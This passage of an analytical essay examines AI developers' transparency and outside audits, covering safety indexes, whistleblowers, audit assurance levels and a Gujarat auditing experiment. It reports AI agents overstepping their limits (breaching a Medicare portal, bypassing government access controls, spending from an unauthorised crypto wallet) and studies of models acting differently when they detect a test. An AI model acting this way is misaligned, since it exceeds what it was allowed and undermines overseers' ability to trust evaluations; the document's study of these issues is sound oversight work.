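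All three companies' scores fell, but by too little to mean much when the scores rest on a panel's judgement. OpenAI's letter grade dropped because its score fell by three hundredths of a point. Further down the ranking, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral failed.

The totals have stayed steady despite larger changes in individual areas. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) adds that the same four had gradually reversed their bans on military uses. Yet OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment, with a wider set of tests and more use of outside testers. A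 company's total can stay level if it improves its testing but weakens its commitments, so the grades for each area are more informative.

These indexes can show which documents a company has published, how its promises compare with its rivals' and whether it has withdrawn any. They can also prompt new disclosures, because companies that submit reports to the transparency team sometimes publish facts for the first time. But neither group can inspect a company's records. As with Wang and colleagues' scores, a higher grade may reflect fuller reporting rather than safer conduct, and eWeek warns that the safety scores do not certify how individual models perform in use. A developer that openly reported terrible safety results could score very well on transparency. And a company that searches thoroughly for faults and publishes them gives a safety panel more reasons to lower its grade than a company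 that doesn't search.

### Nineteen incidents and a late email

Incident reports test a company's openness in a way that system cards don't, because the company doesn't plan or want the incidents. Outsiders can see how long the company took to report them, and sometimes which ones it left out.

OpenAI set up a regular system for reporting incidents only after outsiders exposed one. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had made on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, so their evidence did not depend on OpenAI's cooperation. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such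 behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It published six reports on 16 September and was introducing a new internal process for raising safety issues, as Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most had happened in May or June, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. The latest four dated from June, and OpenAI was unaware of three of them until August or September. In one of the four, an agent got round the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. An honest safety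 report published in July could still have missed incidents like these, because OpenAI did not yet know about them.

OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all such work. This should help the company discover problems sooner, but it does not affect how long the company waits after discovering them. The best evidence on that delay comes from Australia.

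In June one of OpenAI's internal agents, which was researching medical spending, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A senator's request later led the government to release almost 100 pages of emails and texts. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the timing:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since breach |
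|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the flaw exists | 88 |
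| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach, which shows weak monitoring. It found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after another serious incident in July. For the next 29 days, somebody at OpenAI knew that its agent had broken into a government system, but the government did not, and this delay is harder to excuse. OpenAI says it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepts it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

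Security researchers often keep a flaw secret until its owner has fixed it, so that others cannot exploit it. That justifies a delay in telling the public, but not in telling the owner. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*), although his own officials account for the last nine days of the delay. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. Australian investigators can examine their own servers for signs of what the agent took, but they depend on OpenAI for information from the agent's side.

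The number of published incidents is not a measure of how often a company's agents misbehave. It is the product of three quantities:

published incidents = incidents × share discovered × share published

Nineteen reports could mean that OpenAI had 38 incidents, discovered half and published all of those, or that it had 190, discovered a fifth and published half of those. A rival with no reports might have excellent agents or no monitoring. The wiki episode helps a little, because outsiders found it independently and could check whether OpenAI had reported it. If they found ten more incidents and OpenAI had already listed nine of them, there would be good reason to trust its page. But the wiki episode is a single omission from before the framework existed, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI leaves out now.

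### What Frances Haugen's documents showed

Employees can reveal what their company knew and decided not to publish. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave tens of thousands of pages of internal documents to the US authorities and *The Wall Street Journal*. The newspaper's first article based on them, published in September, was about a programme called cross-check.

In 2018, Facebook described cross-check as a second layer of review to make sure it had applied its rules correctly to certain pages and profiles. It said it removed content that broke the rules no matter who posted it. Internal documents showed that cross-check covered 5.8 million users in 2020. Facebook exempted some of them from enforcement altogether and left up rule-breaking posts by others pending a review that often never came. An internal review in 2019 had concluded, "We are not actually doing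 what we say we do publicly."

Facebook replied that criticism of cross-check was fair and that it was already fixing the programme, but said much of the material was out of date. It also defended the programme's aim of taking extra care over posts that needed more understanding. This aim is sensible, since hastily deleting a journalist's war report could do real harm, but it does not explain why Facebook's public account left out the exemptions.

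Facebook's published statistics could not have revealed the problem, because a total of removed posts does not show whose posts moderators had left up. Haugen's documents could, and readers did not have to take her word for it. The documents were the company's own records, which a mistaken or malicious critic could not have produced. They also showed that Facebook's staff had known of the gap for about two years, so its public account was misleading rather than an honest mistake.

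### How OpenAI kept its leavers quiet

Outsiders could not safely take reassurance from the silence of former OpenAI employees. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that the company had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising it, or even mentioning that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign and expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

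Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. *Vox* then published company documents that contained the provision and carried his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from the ban on criticism unless the company had also promised not to criticize them.

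OpenAI's statement that it never used the threat may well be true, but the threat could distort the evidence without being used. Suppose that ten people leave a company, all of them worried about safety, and that each independently has a 50% chance of saying so in public. The chance that all ten keep quiet is about 0.1%, so silence would be strong evidence that they were not all worried. If an agreement cuts each person's chance of speaking to 5%, the chance that all ten keep quiet rises to about 60%, and their silence is very weak evidence. An outsider who did not know about the agreement would mistake it for strong evidence.

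### Two resignations in 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that they put beating rivals ahead of safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

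Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes a reply from Dario Amodei, the chief executive, who wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Amodei also called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman backed the idea.

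These replies are stronger evidence than the size of Coxon's audience. Hubinger still worked at the company he was criticising, and Amodei had a commercial interest in disagreeing, yet both agreed with a judgement about the dangers of a race. Coxon's posts did not identify a promise that Anthropic had broken or give outsiders a record to examine. Outsiders therefore learned more about what people inside the company feared, but very little about what it was doing.

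David Robinson resigned from OpenAI less than a month later, with an essay in *The Atlantic*. He had spent three and a half years there and led the safety team's work on transparency. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought the technology needed, and that AI developers should learn from nuclear power and use layers of backup so that one mistake cannot lead to disaster. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes his complaint as being about the company's culture rather than a missing rule.

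OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving the monitoring of its models. An outsider with access could look for these changes. OpenAI also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, which is what Robinson had doubted.

Robinson was in charge of writing his company's reports, so he could see better than most people what they left out. A system card can list every test and its result without showing whether the testers had enough time, or what happened to a colleague who asked for more. Robinson did not need to accuse anyone of falsifying a report, and he wrote that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices."

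### How far to trust an insider

Even a well-placed employee sees only part of a company. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and Robinson on documents. In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026), the site's founder, Josh Marshall, finds Robinson more credible because he came from outside Silicon Valley and joined OpenAI sceptical of both the great hopes and the great fears about AI. But Marshall also suspects that nobody can work somewhere for three years without absorbing many of its assumptions.

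After Robinson's essay, some people online suggested that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how much stock they own and have sold. On this view, a rich person can resign with little financial risk and may also enjoy the attention. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon said he left two months before his equity was due to vest. Leaving then was financially costly, like Kokotajlo's refusal to sign, and is good evidence that he meant what he wrote. But sincere people can be wrong, and those who resign in protest are likely to be the most worried members of staff, not typical ones.

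Employees who stay take a risk if they share what they know. At the start of October, news broke that three safety researchers had left OpenAI. The company said it had parted with them because they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its rules on access. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, did not think safety researchers should be free to reveal any technical secret they liked, but he objected that OpenAI had not said what kind of information was involved. Without that detail, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was protecting its trade secrets or punishing people who had tried to warn others, and staff can't tell what they may safely say. Some laws now protect whistleblowers, but an employee who is unsure whether they apply may keep quiet.

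An insider also chooses which records to reveal, and outsiders cannot ask for the rest. In the cross-check case, Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content, could at least ask further questions. Facebook had told the Board that cross-check affected only "a small number of decisions". After Haugen's documents came out, the Board questioned Facebook again, and the company conceded that the phrase could mislead. The Board then spent a year examining the programme and concluded in December 2022 that it seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights, which Facebook had said was its aim. Even with Haugen's documents to guide its questions, the Board relied on Facebook to answer them.

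## How an outside audit of an AI developer works

Unlike Facebook's Oversight Board, an auditor with enough access can check a company's answers against its records, its employees' accounts and its models' behaviour. In their January 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require "deep, secure access to non-public information". At the time, only a few recent reviews met even the lowest of their four proposed levels.

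### From the claim to the follow-up

Suppose a developer writes, "We tested this model for biological misuse before release." An audit of that sentence along the lines that Brundage and colleagues recommend would have seven steps:

1. The claim. The sentence would be true if one employee had typed in ten questions the night before the launch. The auditor therefore asks the developer to specify the version of the model, the tests, their dates, and whether the model's safeguards were on. Most readers will assume that the results were reassuring, so the two sides also agree whether the audit covers the results.
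2. The standard. The auditor compares the testing with the developer's own safety framework, a regulation or good practice in the industry. Before any new tests, the auditor writes down which results would count as a failure, so that nobody can move the bar afterwards.
3. The access. The auditor needs the original test logs, the record of who approved the release and when, and two versions of the model: the public one and a "helpful-only" one that does not refuse requests. A refusal shows that a safeguard worked, but not what the model could tell someone who got past it.
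4. The tests. The auditor reruns some of the developer's tests and adds private questions that the developer has never seen. The developer promises not to keep these questions or train on them, and the auditor can plant marker text among them that would later expose a breach. The auditor also compares statistical patterns in the outputs of the tested and released models, to confirm that they are the same model.
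5. The interviews. The auditor asks the testers how much time they had and whether anyone pressed them to soften a result. A complaint like David Robinson's about rushed launches might come out here, because a test log does not show what the testers had no time to try.
6. The conclusion. The auditor reports what the audit covered and left out, how much confidence it justifies, the reasoning and any recommended fixes. The developer may correct factual errors in a draft. If it refused access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it, much as outsiders should be suspicious of a company that stays silent.
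7. The follow-up. The auditor checks that the developer has made the fixes. The conclusion lapses once the developer changes something it depended on, such as the model version or a filter.

Outside evaluators often have too little time to test a model thoroughly. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other outside assessments last more than 20 working days. In a few days, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they have little time to design new ones or follow up an odd result. They may miss a dangerous ability, or report one that a repeat test would have ruled out.

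### Why the audit covers the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole, including models that it uses only internally. Their main reason is what they call abstraction error, in which an auditor describes one part correctly but wrongly treats it as representative of the whole. They give four ways this can happen, and each could make the claim about biological testing misleading:

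- The developer tested its flagship model, while its staff or selected customers use another version with weaker safeguards.
- After the tests, the developer relaxed a filter or gave the model a new tool, such as web search.
- The model refuses a dangerous request in a single chat, but gives the same help piece by piece when it runs inside a larger program that splits up the task.
- The public product has excellent filters, but the servers that hold the model's weights are poorly guarded. A thief could run the stolen model without the filters.

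The auditor looks at the developer's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. A large, unexplained use of chips in the hardware records could be a training run that the developer has not disclosed. Governance records show who had the power to stop a release and what they knew when they approved it.

Besides adding expense, the wide scope creates a risk that the review of an AI company's governance will prove as fruitless as the chemical industry's audits of management systems. Brundage and colleagues guard against this by combining the review with direct tests of models. But an auditor also needs a demanding standard, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing regulations contain few. Most of these regulations require only that a company have some kind of safety policy.

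### Querying a model, inspecting it and reading the files

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the kinds of access that later proposals build on. As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading proprietary systems had mostly been limited to sending a model inputs and reading its outputs.

| Kind of access | What the auditor can see or do | Use in the biological example |
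|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs, read outputs | Ask dangerous questions and try to get round refusals |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | See how close a refusal came to being an answer |
| White-box | See all the model's weights and internal activity, and retrain it | Retrain it briefly to find out whether it has dangerous knowledge that it normally withholds |
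| Outside-the-box | Read documents, code, training data and internal test results | Check what biology it learned from and what the developer's own testers found |

Querying a model is an unreliable way to find rare failures. If the model gives a dangerous answer to a share *r* of relevant requests, the chance of seeing no dangerous answer in *n* random requests is (1 − *r*)^*n*. If the model fails on one request in 1,000, an auditor who makes 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of seeing no failure, and needs about 3,000 requests to reduce that chance to 5%. With white-box access to the model's internals, the auditor can calculate which changes to a request make the model more likely to answer it, and use them to search for failures.

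Companies have resisted deeper access. In 2021, Google told European lawmakers that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case for querying, arguing that it allows the same tests to be used on any model, carries less risk than deeper access, and faithfully shows how the system would behave in practice. But it treats querying as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more, so it only partly disagrees with Casper and colleagues.

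Deeper access carries risks. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator could work out a model's size from its output probabilities, or carry know-how from one developer to another. One remedy is to let auditors run any analysis they like on a model without being able to copy its weights. Another is to use a "clean team", as companies do in mergers, which studies confidential files but takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. Charnock and colleagues also suggest matching access to the stakes, so that auditors can only query the model when reviewing a minor update but get full access when the decision to release a model depends on the result.

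### The four assurance levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) is a grade for how much confidence an audit justifies. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels and say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, with filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 |
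| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box; samples of logs; records of decisions and compute; staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years | White-box for all models; any process, decision or relevant employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
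| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and short-notice inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor focuses on one system. They might find that it gives dangerous instructions when its filters are off, or that the company's documents contradict its policies. The auditor could not tell whether staff do what the documents describe, and their conclusion would soon be out of date.

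An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and reruns a sample of the company's internal tests to check that staff ran them as described. Such an audit could catch a developer that ran 20 tests and published only the 12 it passed. It could miss a problem in a department the auditor did not sample, or a model the company kept secret.

Auditors at AAL-3 stay for years, watch major training runs and releases as they happen, and may look into anything, so most attempts at concealment would fail. But Brundage and colleagues concede that someone who expects the company to cheat whenever it can would not rely on such an audit when the stakes are very high.

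AAL-4, which is meant for that sceptic, borrows from arms-control treaty verification and assumes that a well-resourced company is trying to deceive its auditors. Several independent teams would check one another's work, employees could earn bounties for reporting hidden chips, and secure hardware (described later) would make records hard to falsify.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year, given some investment. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible during 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They suggested these could be defined as companies that, within the past year, had produced a system no more than three months behind the best.

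At AAL-1, the lowest level, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, so much of the audit is disclosure to an expert reader rather than verification. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions would not call this an audit, but argue that it still provides better evidence than a company's assessment of itself. That is true as long as the report states the level, because a customer who reads only that outsiders "audited" a model may assume the audit was closer to AAL-3.

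At the next level, AAL-2, an auditor could have checked OpenAI's promise to give its Superalignment team 20% of its compute. The auditor would have seen records of how the company allocated its chips, and could have reported within months that the team was getting far less than promised. Auditors below AAL-3 would probably still have to trust that the records were complete, because independently tracking computing power is technically difficult. But nobody has suggested that OpenAI falsified its records, so reading them might have been enough.

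### Claims too vague to verify

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) discusses the risk that people lose control of AI systems, and thinks it is too early to talk of auditing. She works for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, but was writing in a personal capacity. She argues that an auditor would need a claim precise enough to be true or false and an accepted way to measure the risk, and that both are missing. Companies report scores on tests of whether their models behave as intended, but it is hard to know whether training has made the models safer or only better at the tests. She adds that no company makes public claims that cover all the important questions.

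How damaging this is depends on the claim being audited. An auditor can use logs to establish whether a developer ran a particular test before a given date. It is harder to establish whether a model could help an amateur make a weapon, because the answer depends on how well test questions represent laboratory work. Nobody has a settled method for showing that the chance of losing control of next year's models is acceptably low, so an auditor who certified this would make a guess look more reliable than it is.

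Cotra values verification but thinks producing evidence is more urgent. Outside investigators would form hypotheses about risk, look for ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as they could. Rival developers could then copy what works, independent scientists could join the debate about standards, and readers could tell a competent evaluator from a lenient one. Her example is METR's August 2026 report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. METR described its methods in an appendix but did not publish its prompts or code. She accepts that readers must still trust an evaluator not to lie.

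Cotra's proposal is similar to that of Brundage and colleagues, who also want auditors to choose their own methods and to evaluate practices as well as verify claims. The two proposals differ more on what the public should see. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board and sometimes to regulators, and a standard summary to everyone else, while Cotra wants outsiders to see enough evidence to disagree with the auditor.

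Cotra has the better case on the risk of losing control of AI, because a summary is of little use when experts disagree about how to reach its conclusion. But evidence about biological misuse may be dangerous to publish. Canada's AI safety institute has proposed a compromise, which the UK AI Security Institute summarises as maximum transparency about an evaluation's aims and methods, while withholding sensitive material such as biological datasets.

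### Models that behave differently under test

Even a precise claim and good access may not be enough if a model treats its auditor differently from its ordinary users. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, and their co-authors published a study of this problem, *user awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues). They gave Anthropic's Claude the names and email addresses of 280 users, in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities, and ordinary Americans. They set Claude the same tasks for each user, such as predicting its own behaviour in a dilemma, grading an answer and handling a borderline harmful request.

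The average differences were small. Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had just chosen was 1.4 percentage points lower with well-known AI figures than with ordinary users. The differences were larger for some individuals. On borderline requests, compared with ordinary users, Claude was suspicious of Amanda Askell, who leads its character training at Anthropic, 7.3 points less often and of the linguist Emily Bender 14 points more often. Because the effect varies by person, an auditor cannot correct for it by adding a fixed amount to every result. The effect also extends beyond Claude. Of 24 models from six families, 22 stated lower confidence when the user was Askell, and the difference was statistically significant for 16.

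Auditors may miss the effect of a user's identity if they rely on a model's written reasoning. In a comparison by Zhong and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, mentioned the user's identity in 30% of the reasoning examined, but the newest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%. The study does not show models hiding dangerous abilities from auditors, and Claude refused requests from famous AI figures about as often as requests from anyone else. An auditor can repeat a test under several invented names, as Zhong and colleagues did, although models can sometimes recognise a person by writing style alone.

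A model may behave very differently when it recognises that it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into taking a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt said that the environment was a test of behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% without it and 53% with it). The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, they undermine the argument that auditors can reliably learn how a model behaves in practice by querying it.

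Access to a model's internals can help an auditor check a developer's findings. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a figure that Anthropic obtained with tools that read a model's internal states. Using these tools, Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. An auditor who could only query the model could not check this figure. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the safety results.

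Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, concludes that auditors must observe a model when it does not recognize that it is being tested. Krywko reports this view in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, along with a reply from Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce. Steinhardt doubts the value of having people review random samples of real use because "it doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen."

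Random samples of conversations are unlikely to catch rare dangers such as biological misuse. Suppose one conversation in ten million is a serious attempt to get help with a biological weapon. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would have about a 1% chance of including one, and the model would already have answered by the time an auditor read it. Random samples are better for finding common faults, such as false claims to have finished a task. An auditor could also use them to check whether a model behaves the same way in everyday use as it does in tests, which would help the auditor judge how far to trust tests for rarer dangers. Steinhardt told Krywko that the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

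### Documents and people

Chiodo also told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily," because giving them a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, and either way they can't get anything done. He exaggerates, since auditors can search files and take samples, and Facebook's documents revealed a good deal about cross-check. But Frances Haugen had worked at Facebook and knew what to look for. An outsider auditing an AI company needs somebody to explain which of its thousands of test runs mattered and which decisions staff never wrote down.

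People can also mislead an auditor, deliberately or because they saw only part of what happened. Interviews and logs work best together because an engineer can point to the relevant log, and the auditor can check the engineer's account against it. Brundage and colleagues include some interviews even at AAL-1. Chiodo warns, however, that auditors who spend months among a company's staff may grow too friendly with them to criticise the company. This problem is related to the question of who chooses and pays the auditors.

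He also thinks that an audit team must have the same roles as the development team, because auditors cannot properly examine work that none of them understands. For the biological claim, the team would need at least a biologist, someone who trains models, a security specialist and someone who knows how companies make decisions. Brundage and colleagues doubt that many organisations have all these skills. They suggest that a lead auditor hire specialist subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole report.

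### Standards and staff in late 2026

In September 2026 Krywko reported that no standard existed for what a rigorous AI audit involves. Evaluators had made more progress on the conditions under which they work. The AEF-1 standard requires that they have enough access for the question they are studying, disclose conflicts of interest and refuse payment that depends on the result. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also calls for evaluators placed inside companies to have access equal to that of highly privileged employees, private conversations with staff, and the right to publish after a time-limited process for removing sensitive details. The signatories note that some evaluators have begun to use AEF-1, but that "far more work will be necessary".

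Governments and accountants are also writing guidance. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which covers nine countries and the European Union. In the United States, the accountants' professional body and an AI insurance company now offer a service that combines a conventional examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the service but warns that the White House accord does not define who may act as an assessor or what independence requires. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter entry rules, but she is right that the accord leaves both points undefined.

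No official body yet inspects the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend one modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body would set standards, repeat some audits to check them, and withdraw accreditation from auditors who do poor work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single institution to handle both accreditation and funding.

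Demand for auditors is growing faster than these institutions. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The six companies in the White House accord have promised to hire auditors by 31 December. At the estimated price of an AAL-2 audit, auditing all six would cost more than $6 million, which is little for companies of their size. Finding people with the right skills is harder. Politics may shrink the pool further. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long supported work on AI risk.

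Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, including graduate students, to fill some of the gap. They also want carefully limited legal protection for auditors, who might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of being sued. Many people with the expertise own shares in the companies that need auditing. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake in a company from leading its audit. They would still let these people work on it in a smaller role if they disclosed their shares, because excluding them altogether could leave too few qualified people.

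## Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most markets, the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor, and the six companies in the White House accord are about to do the same. This gives the auditor a conflict of interest, because if it reports bad news, it may lose next year's contract and other companies may hear that it is difficult. TRUSTe's conflict was extreme because it earned its fee only if it approved a website.

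The choice of auditor matters even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five firms could audit a developer with a serious flaw in its safeguards. Four would report the flaw, but the fifth, which sincerely holds a less demanding view of safety, would not. A random draw would give the developer a 20% chance of a clean report. If the developer chooses the auditor and knows the firms' reputations, it can guarantee a clean report by picking the fifth. The lenient firm will also win more work over time, which gives the others a reason to become more lenient. Brundage and colleagues warn that competition for clients can turn auditing into "rubber stamping", as they think it did in finance before the 2008 crisis.

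### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to deal with this conflict comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change who chose and paid the factories' auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to both the plant and the regulator. The rules were strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for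 an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around Gujarat's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, a random half of them came under a new system with four changes:

1. Random assignment. The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to accept it.
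2. A central pool. The auditor's fee came from a common fund instead of the plant. It was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to pay for real measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Re-measurement. Staff from engineering colleges went back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
4. Bonuses for accuracy. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

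Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. Duflo and her co-authors could then compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| The same, when colleges re-measured | 19% | 14% |
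| All readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, the colleges found 59% of soot and dust readings above the limit, while auditors reported only 7% above it. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. Auditors who wanted only to flatter clients had no reason to hide very good readings, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that some saved money by writing down a figure just below the limit by default instead of measuring.

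The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement came from the changed incentives and not from better auditors. Auditors were still not entirely truthful under the new system, as the 39% in the table shows.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for much of the difference, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. The dirtiest plants appear to have cut their pollution the most, while the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This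 fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Accurate audits probably would not have reduced pollution without a regulator willing to act on them.

### Why no single reform gets the credit

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them at once. There were too few plants to test the changes separately. Even a larger experiment that did so might have been misleading, because each change could fail alone and still be necessary for the combination to work. An auditor who gets a higher fee but expects no checks can keep the money and invent the readings. If auditors are checked but plants still choose them, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. A randomly assigned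 auditor whose fee does not cover the cost of measuring will probably not measure.

The evidence on the bonuses is weaker. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system when the bonuses began. The jump looks like an effect of the bonuses, but Duflo and her co-authors did not randomise when the bonuses began, and something else could have changed at the start of the year. Higher pay alone probably had little effect, because auditors under the new system received about 21,000 rupees more per plant, while doing the work properly cost them about 26,000 more than not doing it.

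The old system already had certified auditors, compulsory rotation and a severe penalty for lying, yet more than a quarter of its readings were falsely reported as within the limit.

### What influences a factory inspector

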